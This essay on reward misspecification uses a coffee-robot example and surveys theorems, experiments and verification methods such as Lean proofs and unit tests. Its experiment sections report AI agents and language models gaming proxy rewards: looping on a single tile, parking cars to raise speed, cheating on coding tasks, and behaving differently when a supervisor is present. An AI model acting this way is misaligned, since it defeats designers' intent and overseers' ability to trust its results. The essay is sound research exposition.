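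The CoastRunners score counted the targets correctly, but sometimes the agent can make the measurement itself wrong. If a pressure pad on the desk registers deliveries, the coffee robot can collect its 10 points by putting down an empty cup. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a 2016 thought experiment in which a cleaning robot, rewarded for seeing no mess, closes its cameras. Coding tests that a program can pass without solving the problem have the same weakness.

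Finally, a reward may rank every run correctly in the situations its designer considered but fail in one they overlooked. During a fire alarm, for example, the robot should keep out of the way of people leaving along the corridor, but it still loses a point for every step it waits.

### What happens to the things left out

Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when it isn't. They describe the world by a list of attributes that the designer values, and they make these assumptions:

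- The designer's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The reward rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
- The robot moves through feasible states and eventually pushes the reward as high as it can go.

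If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward counts.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Assume that no attribute can go below zero, since the sum of squares rises with an attribute only above that point. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, where utility is 16, and its reward counts only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources evenly towards those two, utility climbs to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, then falls to 14.1, when revenue and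 engagement are at 7.07 each and the other two are at zero. The reward rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, and a designer who checked the system when utility was 20 would have seen a real improvement.

The second theorem concerns how far utility can fall. Suppose that for every number u, the feasible states with a utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any u and any incomplete reward, the robot eventually brings utility down to u or lower, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound. Conversely, if the condition fails, the robot can optimise some incomplete reward without this happening.

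For the coffee robot, let promptness p and care k both start at 0, and let utility be p + k. Suppose that reaching a promptness of p lowers care by p²/10, and that the reward counts only promptness. Utility peaks at 2.5, when p = 5. If care can't fall below −5, the robot stops at p ≈ 7.1 with a utility of 2.1, and the designer is still better off than at the start. With a floor of −40, the robot reaches p = 20 and utility falls to −20. With a floor of −90, utility falls to −60. The damage grows without limit as the floor drops, because each additional unit of promptness lowers care by more than the last. If each unit of promptness always reduced care by half a unit, utility would keep rising and leaving care out of the reward would do no harm.

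The harm from an omission depends on how low the floor is. A robot whose reward omits spilling can at worst waste a cup of coffee, but one whose reward omits people's safety can do far worse. The theorem also assumes that everything the designer values competes for the same resources. If holding the cup level took the robot no extra time, it would gain nothing by spilling, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

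### Rewards that never disagree

A designer might hope for a simplified reward that is always safe to increase, even though it leaves things out. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this idea a definition. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

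where J₁ and J₂ are the policies' values under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising one can never lower the other. A constant reward is unhackable with every other reward, and so are two rewards that rank all policies identically. The interesting question is whether anything else qualifies.

Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to its owner. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, with nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable with respect to the owner's reward. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner would prefer to have those two rooms cleaned.

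The reward for two rooms is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, which earns 0.5 under both rewards. Another cleans the kitchen every time and the attic 40% of the time. The written reward ranks the second policy lower, at 0.4, although it is worth 1.4 to the owner. Without randomness, policies that the written reward ranks differently are at least one point apart, which is enough to make up for an uncleaned kitchen. With randomness, the gap can be as small as 0.1, while the kitchen is still worth a full point.

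Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions, for rewards that depend only on the present step. If all stochastic policies are allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank the policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's value is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The visit counts record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. In the space of visit counts, policies of equal value lie on a plane, and the planes for different values are parallel. If the planes of two rewards tilt differently, some small change of policy raises its value under one reward and lowers it under the other.

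Allowing only policies close to the best one, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still contain all the small variations of some policy, which is all the proof needs. With a finite set, such as the deterministic policies, every reward has a non-constant, unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently. Changing the reward gradually until two policies first tie, just before they would swap places, produces such a partner. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this proof also requires that the visit counts not all lie on one line. If they did, a tie between two policies would be a tie between all of them. Restricting the policies to a finite set therefore lets a designer use a reward that ties some policies the intended reward ranks differently, but not one that reverses their order.

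The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. It counts every reversal, however small, and it counts policies that earn little written reward but much true reward, which training is unlikely to find. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change by accident. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition clearly too restrictive and proposes that reward hacking should mean a fall in true reward below some threshold. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts errors by their effect on true reward during training and finds that not all are harmful. The theorem shows that a designer can't get a guarantee from the ranking alone, but it doesn't predict how much harm a given reward will do.

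### More capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the harm experimentally in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations: road traffic, COVID response, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. Four rewards gave the right things the wrong weights. Another four substituted a different quantity for the goal or left out part of it, and one measured the right quantity over too small an area. For each reward, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest being 100 to 10,000 times as big as the smallest.

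True reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the fall was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a motorway. The goal was a short average commute, but the reward was for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Large ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This kept the more numerous cars on the motorway moving fast but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck.

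Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable in three other ways, each in one simulation. Longer training in Riverraid, finer control of acceleration in traffic and more testing for infections in the COVID simulation all tended to lower true reward, though the extra testing lowered it only slightly. In most cases the written and true rewards were positively correlated, so a designer who checked only the correlation would have seen little reason to worry.

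Four of the nine rewards caused no such harm as networks grew, and whether the other five all did depends partly on whose intent is treated as the true one. In the glucose simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they take the true reward to be the patient's costs, but a doctor might well disagree.

Experiments with language models have since given mixed results on the effect of model size. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of small grid-based safety tests into text and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of them. One is a boat race in which the agent earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden score measures progress around the track. The 7-billion and 14-billion models both learned to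 step on and off a single tile, which earned about 22 points by the written reward and about 0 by the hidden score. The much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking ran proper laps without any training on the task and scored 24 by the written reward and 48 by the hidden score. Laps thus earned barely more written reward than the loop. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to exploration, since the smaller models found the loop at once and never tried a lap.

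In another of their tests, the written reward deducts points for a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always deducts them. The better runs of the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 by the written reward and 10 by the hidden score, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. The hidden score rose with model size here, unlike in the five cases from 2022. By these rounded figures, the gap between the two scores is 15 points at both sizes, although Çağatan and Zhao describe it as narrowing. The larger model had not finished training.

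Other studies also differ on the effect of model size. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with a weak model marking the answers. At all three sizes, the share of newly credited points that were credited wrongly began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a size threshold for hacking in its coding tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that larger models were more vulnerable, but the models compared had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the difference probably has more to do with model family than size. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), more capable models generally cheated more on impossible coding tasks, yet newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, does not infer a general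 effect of scale from comparisons like these, because the models also differ in training and other respects.

The evidence on training is more consistent. The Qwen2.5 models showed no such gap before reinforcement learning, and the wrongly credited share in the medical study grew during training. In *Countdown-Code*, reinforcement learning raised one model's hacking rate on a separate coding benchmark from 3% to 17%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found an exploit rate of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% on the same tasks for R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning. True quality doesn't always fall steadily with more optimisation, though. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) optimised without training, by sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With more samples, true quality sometimes fell from the start, and sometimes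 stayed flat or fell before rising again.

### One bit or many

If the only possible error is a reversal of the whole reward, the designer can detect it by comparing the returns of two runs where one is clearly better, such as a prompt delivery and no delivery. A reversed reward gives the higher return to the run with no delivery. The comparison has to use the final quantity that training increases. In the GPT-2 incident, the reward model's own scores had the correct sign, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

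This changes quickly when the error is smaller, as in the example of the robot with three rooms. The robot has eight deterministic policies, one for each selection of rooms, and they form 28 pairs. The owner is indifferent in six of these pairs and prefers one policy in the other 22.

| Reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Error | Right order | Tied | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1 | All signs reversed | 0 | 0 | 22 |
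| 1, 1, −1 | One sign reversed | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| 1, 0, 0 | Two rooms left out | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | One room left out | 16 | 6 | 0 |

Any of the 22 comparisons reveals the error if every sign in the reward is reversed. When only one sign is reversed, more than half of the comparisons still look correct, so checking a single trusted comparison is not enough. The coffee robot has the same problem, because a reward with only the arrival bonus reversed still ranks a prompt delivery above no delivery.

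The remedy is to compare runs that differ in only one term of the reward. Comparing a delivery at step 3 with one at step 20 checks the sign of the step reward, because only the number of steps differs. Comparing a delivery at step 20 with a run that times out at step 20 checks the bonus, because only arrival differs. If a reward has ten separate terms, the designer can list them from the formula and check all ten signs with ten such comparisons.

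No such list exists for a specification gap. The coffee robot's reward passes both comparisons and still ignores spills. To expose the omission, the designer would have to compare a run that spills with one that doesn't, and a designer who had thought of that would probably have put spills in the reward already. Wrong weights are easier to find because the reward already includes the relevant terms, but each comparison only puts a limit on a weight. Comparing the hurried run with the careful one shows only whether the spill penalty is above or below 6.

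The two errors are hard to separate in a reward model because it has no separate terms to test. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of a good answer and one altered to exploit the model. On average, each model scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. But one model did so in only 21% of pairs in a category the paper calls hedge stripping. Its sign was effectively reversed for those answers, and a designer who compared a few pairs at random would probably have missed it.

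## What can a theorem prover establish about a reward function?

Comparing a delivery at step 3 with one at step 20 checks the sign of the coffee robot's step reward for those two runs only. A theorem prover is software that checks proofs people build in it. A designer can use one to prove the same ordering for every pair of arrival times. The designer can also prove that code computes its formula, and that the best policy in a small model behaves as required. In each case someone first has to write the statement to prove, and that statement can be wrong.

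### How Lean checks a proof

Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, introduce the method with a very small program. It should compute the derivative of the function log(1 + eˣ), but it returns 1/(1 + eˣ). The programmer states in Lean that for every x the program's output equals the derivative. Lean displays this statement as a goal, and the programmer transforms it with commands called tactics. One tactic replaces names with their definitions, and another applies the rules of differentiation. The goal is then

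1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

which is true only at x = 0. Nobody can complete this proof, so the program must contain an error, and the right-hand side shows what it should have returned. The error happens to be a missing minus sign, since 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) would have been correct. Once the programmer fixes it, the same tactics complete the proof.

Tactics can be long and complicated, but nobody has to trust them. They generate a full proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. People still have to trust the kernel, the axioms and the statement being proved. Selsam and colleagues give the example of a single bad axiom, x/x = 1 without the condition that x is not zero. From this axiom, one can prove that 0 = 1, and from that any statement at all.

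### From the formula to the code

Selsam and colleagues used this method to build Certigrad, a system for training models by gradient descent. The user describes a calculation as a graph of operations, some of them random, and the loss is the expected sum of the graph's final values. As their main result, they proved that the expected value of the gradients Certigrad samples is the true gradient of the loss. Working through the proof exposed two errors in a short piece of code for storing intermediate results. It also revealed that the specification held only under conditions nobody had written down, such as that every node in the graph has a unique name. Training took 7% longer per pass through the data than with TensorFlow, a standard library.

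The project's motivating example is a sign error. Suppose part of a training objective is the average log-probability that a standard normal distribution gives to samples with means μᵢ and variances σᵢ². This equals −½[Σ(σᵢ² + μᵢ²) + n log 2π], where n is the number of dimensions, but the programmer writes −μᵢ² instead of +μᵢ². The program then rewards means for moving away from zero when it should penalise them. It still runs but gives disappointing results, which people usually blame on noisy data or a poor choice of model. A numerical check would show that the answer is biased but not why, whereas an attempt to prove the program correct would fail at the faulty term.

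The same kind of theorem could cover the paired minus signs that turn a reward into a loss and a loss into an update. It would prove that training moves the agent towards higher values of the reward as written, and one missing minus sign would block the proof. But Certigrad's theorem holds for whatever cost the user supplies. If the coffee robot's designer mistakenly writes +1 per step, the theorem will still hold, and the gradient will be correct for an objective the designer didn't intend.

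*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to modern networks. It lets a programmer define, train and analyse a network inside Lean, and a theorem guarantees that the derivatives of any supported graph are correct if those of its individual operations are. TorchLean also formally defines returns and other parts of reinforcement learning. Lean rejects programs whose arrays have incompatible shapes, a common source of bugs, but this check can't catch a sign error because negating an array doesn't change its shape. The proofs don't cover the fast routines that run on graphics processors. George and colleagues also warn that a certificate obtained with the wrong attention mask or batch axis "is still a certificate, but not for the intended computation".

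Certigrad has similar limits. Its proofs are about real numbers, but the program uses floating-point arithmetic and an unverified matrix library. Selsam and colleagues treat rounding as a separate, well-understood class of error. That seems fair for signs, since rounding rarely turns a penalty into a reward.

Connections between proved and unproved code are a more serious worry. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs, some of which crashed servers. The bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the shim layer, which connects proved code to everything around it, according to a passage quoted in Faria's 2017 mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. The team spent more than eight months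 looking for bugs in the proved protocols and found none. MIT's lecture notes on the paper, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, add that a specification can guarantee too little or too much, for instance about whether a request runs at most once.

Fonseca and colleagues contrast the clean protocols with the known protocol bugs of unverified systems. Jones (2017) replies on the same mailing list that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other techniques for the same money. His point about cost is fair, but it doesn't affect the finding about where the bugs were. In a reward system, the equivalent of the shim layer is the code that reads the sensors, combines the terms and passes the total to the optimiser. GPT-2's sign error was in code of this kind, so a proof about the reward model alone would have missed it.

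### Two theorems about the coffee robot

If arrival earns a bonus B and each step earns c, arriving at step T returns B + cT. The designer wants sooner to be worth more, which in Lean becomes the claim that whenever T < T′,

B + cT > B + cT′

Subtracting B and rearranging leaves c(T′ − T) < 0. Since T′ − T is positive, the claim holds exactly when c is negative. The designer can therefore prove the claim for c = −1 and disprove it for c = +1, where the goal becomes T > T′ and contradicts the assumption. For the coffee robot, the theorem covers all 153 pairs of arrival times from 3 to 20, and it would still hold with a time limit of a million steps.

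The theorem above does not depend on B, so checking the sign of the bonus takes a second theorem. If the time limit is N steps, an agent that arrives at the last step gets a total reward of B + cN and one that never arrives gets cN, so arriving is better exactly when B is positive. Together, the two theorems prove that going straight to the desk is the best plan, because the earliest arrival beats every later one and even the latest beats never arriving.

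The slip in c showed up because the designer had stated the intent twice, once as a formula and once as an ordering, and the two disagreed. Lean can't determine which is wrong. If the robot carries hot soup through a crowded room, the designer may want it to move slowly, in which case the mistake is in the theorem. A second statement also helps only if its author doesn't repeat the original error. Suppose the designer thinks of the total as a cost, writes +1 per step, and correctly proves that sooner arrivals have lower totals. The software maximises the total, so the robot dawdles despite the valid proof. Both theorems concern arrival time, and neither covers spills.

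Reward models are much harder to treat this way. Arrival times are numbers, so "sooner" has an exact meaning, but nobody has a formal definition of a more helpful answer. Size is another obstacle. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. He adds that treating the network's floating-point numbers as real numbers would make the conclusions irrelevant, because numerical bugs occur in practice.

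### Conditions on the best policy

A designer can also prove properties of the behaviour that a reward produces. The coffee robot's situation is a cell and a step count, with at most 84 combinations, so the designer can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. The designer can then write the required behaviour as a formula in temporal logic, a language for conditions on sequences of events. People often misread its operators, such as "always" and "eventually". A prover can handle this kind of problem, but engineers more often use a model checker, which explores all the possible situations automatically.

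The table applies three conditions to the best policy under each combination of signs.

| Each step | Arrival | Best policy | It eventually arrives | It arrives within five steps | If it arrives, it arrives within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +10 | Arrive at step 3 | True | True | True |
| +1 | +10 | Arrive at step 20 | True | False | False |
| −1 | −10 | Arrive at step 3 | True | True | True |
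| +1 | −10 | Never arrive | False | False | True |

A robot that dawdles until step 20 still meets the requirement "it eventually arrives". The conditional in the last column holds even if the robot never arrives, which is what happens when both signs are wrong. A statement that begins "if it arrives" is then true whatever follows, which logicians call vacuous truth. A designer who proved only the conditional could therefore have a correct theorem about a robot that never delivers coffee. The usual safeguard is to prove separately that the condition is met, in this case that the robot arrives.

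All three conditions hold when only the bonus has the wrong sign, since this corridor has no charging dock to expose the error.

The result also depends on the numbers in the model. If each move fails one time in ten, "within five steps" is no longer certain, so the designer has to require a probability instead. The robot needs three successful moves out of five, which it achieves in 99.1% of runs. If moves in the real corridor fail one time in five, the figure is 94.2%, and a proof of "at least 99%" does not apply to that corridor. The theorem also does not cover the policy that training produces, which may not be the best one. For a trained network, the designer would need a further proof about its weights, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection about size applies to that proof.

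### Axioms that exclude every preference

Vacuity is harder to spot in a long piece of formal mathematics. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) proves von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem in Lean and proposes the proof as a foundation for AI alignment, among other fields. The theorem derives a utility function from preferences between gambles, provided the preferences satisfy the four classical axioms. Reward learning looks like an application because it also turns preferences into numbers.

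The printed version of the continuity axiom, however, is too strong. It applies to any gambles p, q and r where p is at least as good as q, q is at least as good as r, and p is strictly better than r. It requires some mixture of p and r, with a nonzero chance of each, to be strictly better than q. Suppose p and q are both coffee for certain, and r is no coffee. The axiom then requires some gamble between coffee and no coffee to be strictly better than coffee for certain. Independence implies that every such gamble is worse, because it adds a chance of getting no coffee.

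Only a person who is indifferent between all gambles can satisfy these axioms as Li prints them, in words or in Lean, and any constant utility represents such a person. A proof from these axioms can still pass the kernel, because the kernel does not check whether the axioms exclude everyone of interest. A simple repair is to apply the axiom only when p is strictly better than q and q strictly better than r, as in the usual textbook version.

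Even with that repair, the theorem assumes most of what has to be learned in reward learning. It starts from one person's complete ranking of every gamble over a finite set of outcomes, whereas a reward model is trained on a limited number of unreliable comparisons by many people. The theorem also gives only a utility for outcomes. Deriving a reward for each step requires the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues.

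The repaired axioms don't determine the sign either. If someone reverses every preference, all four axioms still hold, and the theorem gives −u instead of u.

### Statements written by language models

Until recently, the main reason not to use theorem provers was the labour of writing proofs. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code, whose proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Kleppmann expects language models to make such proofs much less work, because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. The hard part will then be knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about. Kleppmann considers this progress, since a specification is much quicker to write than a proof. The gain is smaller for reward functions, because the coffee robot's proofs took only a few lines of algebra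 and the difficulty was always in deciding what to prove.

Kleppmann also imagines language models translating between ordinary language and formal specifications, and calls the risk of losing subtleties in translation manageable. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures that risk for programs checked by Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. In Verus, a contract states what a function may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its output. For 762 tasks, five language models working in four set-ups produced 13,716 files, each containing a program, a contract and a proof. Verus accepts a file if the program provably meets its contract, so a loose contract makes acceptance easier.

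One of the tasks was to return the shortest list in a collection of lists. A generated contract required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to be one of the lists in the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a function could return [9] and still meet this contract. The actual program was correct, so the verifier accepted the file. Like a reward that omits spills, the contract leaves out part of what was intended.

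Wang and colleagues ran three further checks on the accepted files. They looked for vacuous contracts, where either no input met the assumptions or every output met the guarantee. They tested the contracts on examples of right and wrong behaviour, and they tried to prove each one equivalent to a reference contract. Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three checks. On the examples, 23.6% of the accepted files failed, and of the files that passed, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

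The remaining 57.7% were flagged because a proof attempt failed, and sometimes the reference was at fault, so the figure is not an error rate. When Wang and colleagues examined 61 suspicious reference contracts, they judged 36 likely to be defective. One reference lacked a guarantee it should have had, and after the guarantee was added, 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had failed against that reference were equivalent to it. A reward checked against a second statement of the intent can likewise fail the check because the second statement is wrong.

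The vacuity check would not catch the coffee robot's conditional. "If it arrives, it arrives within five steps" excludes some behaviour, such as arriving at step 20, so it is not true of every possible robot. It is vacuous only for a robot that never arrives, and detecting this requires checking the robot as well as the formula.

The prover's own conventions can also cause mistranslations. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 10 − 15 is 0. If a designer formalises the coffee robot's return as 10 − T in natural numbers, every arrival from step 10 onwards gets a return of 0, the same as never arriving. The designer could still prove that arriving sooner is worth at least as much as arriving later, and would find the mistake only by trying to prove that it is worth strictly more.

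### Proof checkers as rewards

A proof checker can also supply the reward itself. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) train language models to write proofs, with a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if not. They also score individual tactics, the steps of a proof. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error receive one value and everything from the error onwards receives another, since later steps depend on a broken one. With 64 attempts per problem, this raised the share of problems that one model solved from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, but made no real difference on ProofNet, a harder set (19.1% before and 19% after).

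This reward is among the most reliable measures of whether a proof is valid, because a model can't get an invalid proof past the kernel with persuasive writing, as it might with a human rater. But Kim and Yun also subtract the average success rate on the problem from each tactic's score, so the sign again depends on how well the group does. If a sound tactic in a failed proof scored 0.5, its extra term would be +0.25 on a problem that a quarter of the attempts solve and −0.25 on one that three quarters solve.

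The larger weakness is in the theorem statement, which the reward does not check. Many training problems began as ordinary mathematical text that a language model translated into Lean. If a translation leaves out a condition and the theorem becomes false, no valid proof can earn the reward. If it introduces contradictory assumptions, anything follows from them, and a proof that exploits the contradiction earns a reward of 1. That reward is correct for the statement as written, but the statement no longer matches the original problem. This is the same kind of specification gap as in the boat race, where the score counted targets accurately.

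### Whiteboards and provers

In 2024, a user of the online forum LessWrong asked whether anyone was working on formally verified software for building AI (*is anyone working on formally verified ai toolchains*). The user worried that researchers might solve the hard problems of alignment and then fail because of an ordinary software bug. One commenter thought it equally important that AI laboratories don't flip the sign of part of a reward function. Another replied that formal methods can't really help with that. They suspected that getting the sign right is part of the specification, where a prover offers little "beyond what a marker and whiteboard (or program and unit tests) give you".

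The reply is largely right about errors in the specification. The proof that c must be negative takes only four lines of algebra, and Lean only confirmed that those lines were correct. Writing the theorem was the useful step, because it required the designer to state the purpose of the reward in a second way.

The reply is less convincing about errors in the implementation. GPT-2's sign error came from a refactor. After a refactor, the old code can serve as the specification, so nobody has to restate the intent. In Certigrad, Selsam and colleagues similarly proved a simple version correct, then wrote a faster one and proved the two equivalent. An equivalence proof would have failed on the GPT-2 change. But a reversed sign shows up on almost every input, so a single well-chosen test would also have found the bug, with far less work. Proof has an advantage over testing for errors that appear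 only in rare cases, such as a reward whose sign is wrong only when a run times out.

A commenter in the thread also argues that safety properties in general cannot be proved, because they are statements about the world rather than about mathematical objects. Even "proven correct" software can fail because of incorrect axioms, incompletely specified components, or hardware faults.

### Narrow safety conditions

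Guaranteed safe AI, a research programme named after the 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* by Dalrymple and colleagues, tries to include the world in the proof. Hatfield-Dodds summarises the proposal as a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI safe according to both. He objects that this only moves the problem, because developers then have to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spent the time asking what could go wrong and why they think it won't. His most extreme example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA-synthesis machines should have to prove that their products are safe for humans. He considers such a proof far beyond present biology.

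The programme's defenders reply that safety conditions can be much narrower than a complete objective. Omohundro writes that formal gatekeepers between an AI and its actuators can ensure that the AI obeys "precise coarse safety criteria". A gatekeeper for the coffee robot might hold a map of the building and block any command that would take the robot into the stairwell. A designer can prove that the gatekeeper blocks these commands whatever the robot's reward function is, even if every sign in it is reversed. The proof relies on assumptions about the position sensor and the brakes, which engineers can test.

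This answers Hatfield-Dodds's objection for conditions that depend on a few measurable quantities, but not for "harms nobody", which is coarse without being precise. It also doesn't confirm that the reward function is right, since a robot can obey the gatekeeper by waiting in the corridor for 20 steps without delivering anything.

By 2025, some supporters of formal methods had given up on proving an AI system itself correct. They wanted verified software around it instead, so that a hostile AI would find fewer vulnerabilities to exploit. This aim is more tractable, but it still has the specification problem. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* warns against simply paying for AI agents to produce Lean-verified replacements for popular open-source programs. Much of what those programs should do is recorded only in old emails, bug reports and the habits of their users, so it would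 be unclear what an agent should prove. The essay describes working out and confirming what a specification should contain as an enormous problem.

### What undecidability excludes

A more radical objection is that proving an AI's good behaviour is impossible even in principle. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) bases part of this argument on Rice's theorem. By this theorem, if some programs have a given property of input–output behaviour and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. The theorem applies to some idealised versions of the transformer, the design behind most language models, because they can carry out any computation.

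Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not among these, because they have finite context length and numerical precision. For them, the argument relies on the weaker result that checking even simple properties of ordinary neural networks is NP-complete. This means there is probably no method that is both fast and right in every case.

Both results concern procedures that must work for every system. They don't rule out a proof about one particular system, especially one designed to be easy to verify. Rice's theorem also applies to reward functions, since a programmer could write a reward whose sign depends on the outcome of an arbitrarily difficult computation. No general procedure could check all such programs, but nobody needs to write a reward that way, and the coffee robot's signs took only a few lines to write.

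Agarwal's other argument is statistical. A fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and two systems may agree on all of those and differ elsewhere. In the paper's example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above its threshold. It counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries none of them can't tell the systems apart. This is a sound argument against relying on tests, but it assumes that a fast verifier has access only to outputs. Proofs work from the text of a program, and a verifier that can read the threshold can immediately check whether it is at most 0.05.

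Agarwal's own experiment checks a network using more than its outputs. Agarwal trained a small network to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region, then applied a method that tracks the range of possible values through the network's layers. The method certified up to 49% of the region. For the whole region, it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. Agarwal treats this as confirmation that a fast and sound verifier must reject some good systems. But the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it might break the requirement somewhere, and the method may have been right not to certify it.

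Agarwal's framework also assumes a mathematically defined function that scores how well aligned a system is. Even a verifier without any of the limits described in the paper would need someone to supply that function and get its sign right.

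## What can unit tests catch?

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. For the coffee robot, a programmer might check that the reward function returns 7 for a delivery at step 3. This test takes a minute to write and runs the real program, including the connecting code that proofs often leave out, but somebody has to know that 7 is the right answer.

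### Where the expected answer comes from

A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. As *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) explains, a detailed specification could do this automatically, but developers often lack one and have to check outputs by hand. Testers call this the oracle problem.

A unit test, like a theorem, helps only if its author doesn't repeat the original mistake. This is a particular problem for reward functions, because the people who write the reward usually also supply the expected answers. Suppose a three-step episode should earn 10 minus 1 per step. A programmer who types +1 per step by accident will expect 7, get 13 and find the mistake. But a designer who wrongly believes the reward should be +1 per step will expect 13, so the test will pass.

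### Testing the coffee robot

A unit test can catch a step reward of +1 without stating an exact return. It only has to require that a delivery at step 3 returns more than a delivery at step 20.

Metamorphic testing extends this idea to inputs that nobody has judged. *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), the report that introduced it, observes that testers usually stop using a test once it has passed. The method changes the input of a passed test in a known way and checks that the output changes as it should. For the coffee robot, a tester could take any run that ends in a delivery before the time limit and insert one extra wait. The return should fall, whatever it was before, but with c = +1 it rises by 1.

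Some tests change the input and check that the output stays the same. For example, the return should stay the same if the robot starts in cell 3, the desk is in cell 0 and every move is mirrored. This test might expose a mistake in how the code handles positions, but it can't detect a reversed sign, because two equal numbers are still equal after both change sign.

Property-based testing generates many random inputs and checks that a stated property holds for each. Hatfield-Dodds, who helps maintain the property-based testing library Hypothesis, describes it as going directly from properties to the implementation and skipping the specification. This avoids writing a full specification, but each property is still a partial specification and can be wrong. For the coffee robot, the property might be that the earlier of two arrivals always earns a higher return. There are only 153 pairs of arrival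 times, so a computer can test them all, which establishes as much as the Lean proof does for a limit of 20 steps.

The table applies six tests to three faulty rewards. Their author has the right signs in mind but has not thought of spills.

| Test | Each step +1 | Arrival −10 | Signs right, spills left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery at step 3 returns 7 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| The best policy reaches the desk | Passes | Passes | Passes |
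| The sooner of two arrivals returns more | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| An extra wait before arrival lowers the return | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Arriving at step 20 returns more than never arriving | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Mirroring the corridor leaves the return unchanged | Passes | Passes | Passes |

"The best policy reaches the desk" is the test closest to what the customer would ask for, but it misses both sign errors because the robot reaches the desk with either error. The mirroring test also misses both. Each of the other four tests detects at least one sign error, but none of the six detects the missing spill penalty.

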